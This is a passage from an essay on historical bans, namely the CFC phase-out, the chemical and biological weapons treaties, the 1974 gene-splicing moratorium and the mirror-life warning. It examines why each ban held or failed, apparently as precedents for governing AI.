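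The 99.5% figure leaves out a large exempt use. Companies may still make unlimited amounts of these chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products such as non-stick plastics. They made or imported 1.95 million tonnes for this purpose in 2024. Weighted by the harm it could do to ozone, feedstock production in 2022 was 96% of its 1993 peak.

Factories use up most of the feedstock, and governments had assumed that only 0.5% escaped. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% does. Leaks at that rate could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. In 2025, members of the Montreal Protocol postponed a decision on feedstock.

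### Why the ban worked

The protocol's success, which some drafters of AI treaties cite as a precedent, has several explanations. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to watch and few executives to persuade. Those companies could also expect to sell the substitutes. American producers also feared that, without a treaty, the United States would restrict CFCs alone and leave the market to foreign rivals. But having few major producers did not guarantee later compliance, because the illegal CFC-11 came from workshops that were cheap to set up and easy to hide.

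The low cost of the cuts probably mattered more. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Such long-range estimates are rough, but acting alone would have paid even if the benefits had been fifty times smaller. A rich country therefore had little to gain by cheating, even if it expected others to cheat.

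The costs of the ban looked low partly because substitutes seemed within reach, and they fell further as companies gained experience. If refrigeration had been impossible without CFCs, governments would have had to weigh skin cancer against spoiled food and vaccines, and many would probably have refused to sign.

Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage and wanted affordable refrigerators. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to substitutes.

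## Poison gas and germ weapons: masks, vaccines and two treaties

Scientists caught illegal CFC makers by measuring the air, but nobody can find a hidden arsenal that way, so the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sends inspectors into factories and weapons stores. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge germ weapons programme after signing it. People can also defend themselves better against gas than against germs. Good masks made gas much less useful to armies than they had hoped, while laboratories that study defences against germs have become a source of danger themselves.

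### The Hague declaration and Ypres

In 1899 governments tried to ban poison gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* outlawed projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread such gases. It applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it, and it lapsed as soon as a country that had not accepted it joined the fighting. Governments could still develop and store gas, and nobody had the right to carry out inspections. Germany, France and Britain all researched chemical weapons before 1914, according to *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015).

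The wording was easy to get round. Early in the war the Germans added an irritant to shells that also scattered shrapnel, so spreading gas was not the shells' sole object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, they opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches. Cylinders are not projectiles, but this was a weak excuse because a Hague convention of 1907 also forbade poison as a weapon.

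The gas killed more than 1,000 French and Algerian soldiers within minutes and injured about 4,000, according to Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*. It opened a gap of nearly four miles in the line. The German commanders had expected so little from the gas that they had no reserves ready to advance through the gap.

Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would use gas too, and that the winds, which usually blew from the west, would help them. Rudolf Binding, a German officer, wrote in his diary that the world would "rage about it first and then imitate us". The British released chlorine at Loos five months later, and in three days it injured more than 2,600 of their own men.

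The Hague declaration would probably have failed even with better wording. The armies were stuck in trenches and desperate to break through, and a government that broke the ban risked little except retaliation.

### Better gases and better masks

Protection against gas came much faster than it had against fire or in coal mines. Within weeks of Ypres, British soldiers had pads of treated cotton to tie over their mouths. In June 1915 the army issued 2.5 million flannel hoods with eyepieces. By January 1917 every British soldier had the small box respirator, a mask with a tube leading to a box of charcoal and other absorbents, which the army could adapt to new gases.

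According to the National Library of Medicine (2017), improved masks had brought gas warfare to a stalemate by the spring of 1917. That July the Germans introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin as well as the lungs. In three weeks it caused over 14,000 British casualties, more than all the earlier gas attacks combined.

The protection masks gave also depended on training and discipline. In March 1918 a British officer surveyed 384 men injured by mustard gas. Nearly 15% had not worn their masks at all during the bombardment, and 44% had taken them off at times. Some had little choice, because officers had to give orders, a telephonist had to speak, and a doctor had to see to the wounded.

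Even effective masks made soldiers fight less well. Fitzgerald quotes a British officer who thought wearing one gave a man the mentality of a "wide-awake vegetable". Armies therefore kept using gas against well-protected troops, to tire them and slow them down. In *Through Clouded Eyes*, a history of masks in the Canadian Corps, Cook argues that gas still mattered after it failed to bring victory at Ypres. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition and a quarter of British.

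### What the casualty figures show

Judged only by the share of gas casualties who died, the early hoods seem to have done nothing. About one in five casualties at Ypres died. In five German gas-cloud attacks on the British between December 1915 and August 1916, by which time the troops had hoods, 1,008 of 4,204 casualties (24%) died.

The share of gas casualties who died is the wrong measure of how well masks worked. A mask that works keeps its wearer out of the casualty figures, so the people counted are mostly those who put theirs on too late or had a faulty one. Deaths per reported fire are a poor measure of smoke alarms for the same reason. For three of the gas-cloud attacks, army doctors also counted the troops involved. Of those troops, about 4% became casualties and 0.7% died.

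Good protection seems to have pushed German gas cloud attacks onto troops with worse protection. After the box respirator became standard, the Germans made no more of these attacks on the British, but they continued them against the French, whose masks were less reliable, for almost another year. In the last one, in July 1917, 136 of the 450 French casualties died.

From July 1917 until the end of the war, British medical stations near the front admitted 160,970 gas casualties, of whom 1.2% died. Masks explain only part of this low death rate. Most of these men had mustard gas injuries, which put many soldiers out of action but killed relatively few, and the figure excludes men who died before reaching a station.

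The differences between countries are also suggestive. The table uses figures from Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War*.

| Country | Gas casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 475,340 | 56,000 | 12% |
| Italy | 60,000 | 4,627 | 8% |
| Germany | 200,000 | 9,000 | 4.5% |
| British Empire | 188,706 | 8,109 | 4% |
| France | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
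| United States | 72,807 | 1,462 | 2% |

Russian soldiers went without good masks for much longer than the others because Russia had weak industry and a slow, corrupt bureaucracy. If Russian gas casualties had died at the average rate for the other countries, about 20,000 would have died instead of 56,000. But historians dispute the Russian figures, and Russian medical care may also have been worse. Even the French total is uncertain, since the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online puts it at 130,000.

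Gas killed about 90,000 people altogether, roughly 1% of the war's dead.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use gas or germ weapons in war, but they could still make and store them. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first, so the protocol in effect banned only first use.

Italy had ratified the protocol but used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Their victims had few masks and no gas of their own. Yet Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States did not use gas on one another's armies between 1939 and 1945, though all four had large stocks.

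Armies in the First World War used more gas after they had good masks, and planned to use still more in 1919. This counts against the explanation that masks had made gas hardly worth using, although James Edmonds, the official British historian of the war, decided in 1947 that gas had "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". Masks had ended the hope of a breakthrough, but commanders still valued gas as a way to wear down an enemy who could not move.

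Gas is less effective against troops who can move, as the enemy usually could in the Second World War. In French records from 1918, gas caused only 3% of one army group's casualties during a fast retreat in March, but 40% when the front stalled that spring. The return of mobile warfare may therefore explain as much of the later restraint in using gas as masks do.

Fear of retaliation also mattered. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany, and told them it was absurd to bring morality into the question. They advised against using gas because it was unlikely to be decisive and Germany would use it in return. Germany had secretly developed much deadlier gases than any used in the First World War, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies probably had them too.

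The political scientist Richard Price puts more weight on taboo. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he argues that decades of legal condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons that were just as cruel. Churchill evidently did not feel this taboo, but his dismissal of the moral objection suggests that people around him did. Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), points to the armies' own habits. Most officers disliked gas and had not planned their campaigns around it, so starting a gas war would have required a long and awkward change of plans.

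Protection probably helped the ban to hold. Masks removed the prospect of a quick victory from a surprise gas attack, so starting a gas war against a prepared enemy now meant years of discomfort on both sides for a small and temporary gain. Masks also reduced the damage from retaliation, which on its own would have made a first attack less risky, but an army that expects a quick victory may not care much about retaliation. Where the victims had no masks and could not retaliate, as in Ethiopia and China, neither law nor taboo prevented gas attacks.

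### Inspectors for chemical weapons

Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. SGR, a British scientists' group, gives very rough figures of 20,000 deaths in Iran and 5,000 among the Kurds. Governments condemned the attacks but did little else at the time. The shock did, however, help finish negotiations on a much stronger treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997.

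The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. Its members may have toxic chemicals only for peaceful or protective purposes, and only in suitable types and amounts. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, experts first set out this principle in full in the early 1930s. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet but still allows substances such as chlorine, which waterworks need.

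The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance in several ways:

- Members declare their weapons and weapons factories, and inspectors watch them being destroyed.
- Chemical companies report the production of listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors visit some of the plants, usually with two to five days' notice, to compare the equipment and records with the reports.
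- Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may cover up unrelated secrets but cannot refuse entry, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's council can stop the visit.

Nobody made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear a demand in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The power may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to tell how much when nobody has used it.

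Destroying the weapons was slow. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of them Russian or American. The original deadline was 2007, but people living near the American stores objected to incinerators, and the army had to develop other methods for some sites. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) then confirmed that its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. VOA quotes it as saying that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

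The Journal reports that some countries are believed to keep secret reserves beyond the stocks they have declared. In 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent, about five months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying nerve gas hit suburbs of Damascus while people slept. According to The Moscow Times, the White House said the Syrian government had killed 1,429 people, including 426 children. Other estimates start at about 400. Vladimir Putin, whose government supported Syria's, called the accusation "utter nonsense". UN inspectors confirmed the use of nerve gas, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker.

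Syria had never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it did so within weeks after the United States threatened air strikes and then agreed on a disarmament plan with Russia. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors got them out of the country during a civil war, and specialists destroyed some of them aboard an American ship.

The attacks continued. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a nerve gas attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation name attackers itself, and in 2021 they took away Syria's voting rights. Meanwhile, OPCW inspectors had found chemicals and activities that Syria had not declared. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited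 the inspectors back, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

Inspections in Syria got rid of most of the known weapons and produced good evidence of cheating, but they could not make anyone act on that evidence. Syria had joined the convention under threat of air strikes, and when it later broke the rules, a powerful ally shielded it from the worst consequences.

### A treaty without inspectors

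The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans members from developing, making or keeping germ weapons. Like the later chemical treaty, it defines these weapons by their purpose, so it would also cover weapons made from organisms that don't exist yet, such as mirror-image bacteria.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory, and the United States was willing to sign without them. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American germ weapons in 1969, so the United States was giving up nothing more by signing.

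| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | About 500 | About four |
| Routine inspections | Yes | No |
| If a member suspects cheating | It can demand an inspection | It can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto |
| Protective research | Allowed, with a limit of one tonne per country for the most dangerous chemicals | Allowed, with no fixed limit |

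Germ weapons are also harder for inspectors to detect than gas. An army that wanted to fight with gas needed thousands of tonnes of it, with large factories and stores. Germs multiply, so a programme can start from a tiny sample without keeping a large stock. Vaccine plants and breweries also use much of the same equipment. Inspectors checking limits on AI training would face some of the same problem, because the same computers can be used for permitted and forbidden purposes.

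### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

Around the time it joined the convention, the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place in a network called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine industry. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they had no good way to check.

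In early April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected a military laboratory in the city, but some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat story could be true.

Meselson and his colleagues could not visit until 1992. They interviewed families, looked at gravestones and worked out where the victims had been on each day. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, they identified 66 people who had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Infected meat would not have reached people in that pattern, so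 the germs must have come through the air.

President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible for the outbreak. By then the world had known about it for more than a decade without settling its cause. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the Biopreparat institutes, exposed the wider programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. Only because of him did American and British experts know where to look when they visited four sites in 1991, where they saw equipment that did not fit their hosts' explanations.

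Inspection can work, as it did in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors spent years there with very wide powers. They noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing germs than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made germ weapons. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and no major power would accept the same treatment.

### The failure of the inspection protocol

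From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat but might learn commercial secrets or details of American defences.

Both objections had some merit. The Soviet Union had hidden its programme inside a plausible civilian industry, and a few short visits to declared sites might well have missed it. But supporters of the protocol could reply that regular visits would make a programme harder and more expensive to hide. A system doesn't have to catch every violation to be useful, as the Montreal Protocol shows, although a missed germ weapon could do far more harm than a few tonnes of illegal CFC.

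The negotiations worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended them. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that without the consensus rule the work could have continued, as some delegates wanted.

### When defence is a source of danger

Some of the secrets the United States wanted to protect came out soon afterwards. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment, using harmless organisms. The agencies wanted to know what an enemy could do. The government considered the projects defensive and therefore legal, but an inspector who found the same things in another country might have concluded otherwise.

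Research on defending against germ weapons can also help an attacker. Scientists grow germs to test vaccines, and they may have to study how a germ spreads to design a detector. An attacker could also vaccinate his own troops before releasing a germ. Since 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been supposed to exchange information each year to reduce suspicions that such work is meant for attack, but many send nothing.

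Vaccines also protect less broadly than masks, because one mask can filter many gases but a vaccine usually works against a single germ. A vaccine may also take weeks to work. People are reluctant to accept even a small risk of side effects to guard against an attack that may never come. In 2003 the American government hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox, but fewer than 40,000 agreed.

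Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, so countries stopped vaccinating, and each year fewer people were immune. Ken Alibek, a former second in command at Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet leadership treated this as a military opportunity. Eradication was still well worth it, since smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines as a scientist at the army's main laboratory for defence against germs, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, saying he had acted alone.

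The FBI's case against Ivins rested partly on genetic tests that linked the anthrax in the letters to a flask in his care. Investigators also pointed to his unusual late hours in the laboratory, his mental health, and his fear that the vaccine programme was about to end. But no witness or physical trace tied him to posting the letters, and some colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the material without anyone noticing. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who turned out to be innocent and won a settlement of several million dollars.

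In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. It said the science alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Neither body said Ivins was innocent. He never stood trial, so no court weighed the rest of the evidence.

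If the FBI was right, the deadliest germ attack in American history came from a programme meant to prevent one. The government responded by expanding such work. Spending on civilian defence against germs rose from roughly $600 million in 2001 to several billion dollars a year, and many more people gained access to dangerous germs. Some of this money bought vaccines and better disease monitoring, which also help against natural outbreaks. But each new laboratory adds a place where an accident or a theft could happen.

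### Why germ weapons stayed rare

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that germ weapons have not spread as many people feared fifty years ago, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention made germ weapons shameful enough that even the Soviet Union hid its own, and that may have stopped other countries from openly following the Soviet example. But it is hard to credit the convention with restraining the Soviet government, which was violating it on a large scale.

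Low military value seems a better explanation for much of the restraint. Nixon's advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield and might infect the side that used them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it gained from discouraging a weapon that poorer countries might afford. The drawbacks of germs came mostly from the weapons themselves, whereas gas lost much of its value because soldiers had masks.

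The threat of retaliation and the taboo against these weapons do little to deter some attackers. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried several times to spread germs but, as far as anyone knows, made nobody ill. Technical difficulty protected the public from those germ attacks, but new tools could make such attacks easier. In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making destructive biology "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

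### The talks in 2025 and 2026

After a conference in 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began discussing verification again, in a working group that also decides by consensus. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the ban. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) raises concerns that governments might not trust a system whose reasoning they could not follow, and that it might leak any secrets in its training data. In November 2025 China called for a binding protocol with effective verification, the kind of agreement that failed in 2001.

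The working group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but by then it had agreed on only about half of its report. By late August 2026 delegates had settled 93.5% of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction, and the United States had questioned wording about legally binding measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over how freely countries should share biological materials and equipment. Some want easier access for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could help someone make weapons.

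Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, leaving delegations five days to finish. The draft would set up bodies to review new science and to help poorer countries. On verification it mainly lists topics for later talks, so even if every delegation accepts it, nobody will yet have the right to inspect a laboratory.

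## Gene splicing and mirror life: stopping until safeguards exist

In 1974 a few molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments while they worked out how to contain bacteria carrying foreign genes. The halt lasted seven months, and the rules that replaced it were loosened as evidence came in. In December 2024 another group of scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. This halt may have to last much longer, because they doubt any protection would be good enough.

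### The 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Another biologist asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread from person to person. Berg could not rule out such a spread, so he postponed that part of the work.

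Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to splice genes, a technique scientists call recombinant DNA. They inserted foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Other laboratories began asking for plasmids, and according to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, some were planning the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up.

Berg's committee, which included Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into a form that bacteria could copy. The committee asked for caution with other animal DNA, but not for a halt. It also wanted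 an international meeting early the next year.

The committee admitted that it was worried about possible rather than demonstrated harm, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

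### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some of them wanted no rules. Lawyers at the meeting warned that an accident could lead to ruinous lawsuits, which seems to have changed some minds. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out a compromise in which most of the work could go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from very dangerous germs, would have to wait.

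The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment to keep organisms inside the laboratory.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Restricted access, and care to avoid making airborne droplets |
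| P3 | Air that flows into the room and not out of it, and ventilated cabinets for the work |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, showers on leaving, and treatment of all air and waste |

Biological containment means using an organism that would die if it escaped the lab. After Asilomar, Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama spent about a year weakening a strain of *E. coli* so that it needed nutrients the human gut does not supply and died when exposed to bile. The strain was also so weak that many biologists disliked working with it.

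A crippled strain qualified only if no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so a one-litre spill might still leave 10,000 survivors. The guidelines therefore combined the two kinds of containment. Work with most kinds of frog DNA required a crippled strain in a P2 laboratory, while human DNA generally required one in a P4 laboratory, because a virus hidden in human DNA would be more likely to infect people.

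### Why the halt held

Few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, and most of them depended on a handful of public funders. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own scientists to comply with the moratorium. The method's inventors had signed the letter calling for it, and other scientists needed their plasmids. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results.

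Waiting also required little sacrifice. The pause the letter called for covered only part of the field, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon decide what came next. Scientists who complied lost some months of work, but so did their rivals.

The 1976 guidelines were harder to keep to, because they had no end date and a race to make human insulin had begun. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

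### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

Experts who reviewed the evidence in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. It had lived in laboratories for decades and did poorly in the gut. That year, biologists also discovered that animal genes contain stretches of extra DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria could not use most animal genes unaltered.

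The NIH also tested the original fear. In a P4 laboratory, its scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA in the bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself.

The NIH loosened the guidelines in stages from January 1979. Within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions, and nobody had traced an illness to spliced genes. The rules were easy to loosen because they were guidelines attached to grants. Congress had considered several bills on gene splicing but passed none, and a law would probably have taken longer to change.

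### What the delay cost

The halt delayed the riskiest experiments by seven months, and the rules that followed delayed some of them for years, especially work on tumour viruses and human genes. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to borrow a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, and the attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated their material. A young company, Genentech, avoided the rules on human DNA by building the gene from chemicals, and made human insulin the same year. American regulators approved it in 1982.

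The harm to patients was probably small, since people with diabetes could already use insulin from pigs and cattle. It is harder to say what cancer research lost. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and signed the letter, soon came to see the whole episode as a mistake.

Watson was right that the danger was smaller than he and his colleagues had feared. But much of the evidence for this came after 1974, some of it from experiments that the NIH ran in its most secure laboratory. The halt was the sort of narrow, temporary ban on research that Crawford accepts, and it did little harm compared with what an epidemic would have done. The later rules are easier to criticize, because they stayed strict for well over a year after evidence began to show that the danger was smaller.

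Other critics thought Asilomar had been too lenient or too private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the participants to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy behind closed doors. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents with no stake in the research spent months studying it, then recommended letting it proceed with a few extra safeguards. Their conclusion was close to the scientists', which suggests that Asilomar could have included more outsiders and still reached a similar result.

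The organisers had also kept germ weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so that the meeting could finish its work on laboratory safety. A voluntary halt among university scientists could not restrain the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme, which was growing at the time and later used gene splicing.

### What mirror life would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things nearly always use only one form. In nature, amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are almost exclusively left-handed, and sugars are right-handed, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

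Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA. The body is slow to break these molecules down and often fails to detect them, so they could make good long-lasting drugs. The molecules cannot reproduce, but a mirror bacterium made entirely of them could.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. One could not evolve from ordinary life, because all of its molecules would have to flip at the same time. Glickstein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND say in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might make one in ten to 30 years.

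Until recently many biologists liked the idea. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among the favourites, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Public funders in the United States, China and Europe supported early work on mirror biology.

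### The warning of December 2024

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror organisms. Some of the 38 authors had long hoped to build mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

Their main worry is that the immune system might fail to clear mirror bacteria, because it recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. To make antibodies, for instance, the body usually cuts a germ's proteins into pieces and displays them to its immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might keep multiplying until they killed their host.

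Other animals and plants seem to have similar weaknesses. In the environment, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat mirror ones. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis uncertain. They also thought a mirror bacterium able to live in only a few places could still do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

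### Why protection would probably fail

A few existing antibiotics might work on mirror bacteria, because the drugs have no handedness or come as a mixture of both forms. WHO thinks scientists could also develop new drugs and vaccines, but making and distributing enough of them in time would be hard, and the bacteria might become resistant. Protecting every threatened species would probably be impossible, just as sunscreen could not have protected every species threatened by ozone loss.

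Adamala and colleagues also considered the solution that had worked after Asilomar, which in this case would mean building a crippled mirror bacterium and keeping it in a secure laboratory. But bacteria evolve, and accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Suppose 20 laboratories worked with mirror bacteria for 30 years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious escape every year. The chance of at least one escape would be about 45%.

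Even if those laboratories contained their bacteria perfectly, the work could still be misused. Once anyone had shown how to make a crippled mirror bacterium, other people could make one without the safeguards. A few surviving mirror bacteria might be enough to start an irreversible spread, whereas in 1976 a few thousand escaped bacteria hardly mattered because they were weak and had plenty of natural enemies.

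### What the scientists asked others not to build

Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, and denying it funding. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They suggested that governments consider new laws and some monitoring of sales of the ingredients. They asked for no new limits on mirror molecules for drugs or on most research into building ordinary cells from scratch.

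Scientists who warn against creating mirror bacteria think society would lose little by giving them up. Their main practical use would be making mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. Drug makers therefore already have a substitute, as match manufacturers eventually did for white phosphorus.

The halt would end if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. This condition differs from the one in 1974, when scientists expected to resume gene-splicing experiments once they had suitable containment, and from proposals to halt AI until it is shown to be safe. Research on protection could continue, including work on detecting mirror bacteria and tests of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues expected this research to give only limited or local protection if someone broke the ban.

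Such research could help someone build mirror life as well as defend against it. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists questions that scientists could study without making mirror life easier to create. Adamala and colleagues wanted any work on countermeasures to be open and international, which would help avoid the suspicion that secret research on germ defences has caused.

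### The response in 2025 and 2026

The warning quickly won support among scientists. In February 2025 they returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting, and mirror life was on the agenda. Later that year John Glass, a synthetic biologist who had signed the warning, told *Nature* that nearly everyone agreed making mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no research group known to be trying to make it.

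Ireland reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, and that falling costs could allow a wider range of people to attempt it. The board's brief, published by the United Nations University, treats mirror molecules as a low risk and self-replicating mirror life as an extraordinarily high one.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, convened an international group to turn the warning into policy. The group's four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, according to *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Involving major funders early makes sense, since control over grants did much to make the 1974 halt work.

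The United States went furthest, barring federal funding for creating mirror organisms in a policy issued on 20 July (United States Government, 2026). The rule is in a footnote, which classes creating them as "dangerous gain-of-function research", the policy's term for work that makes a germ more harmful. Scientists who fail to report such work can lose federal research money for up to five years.

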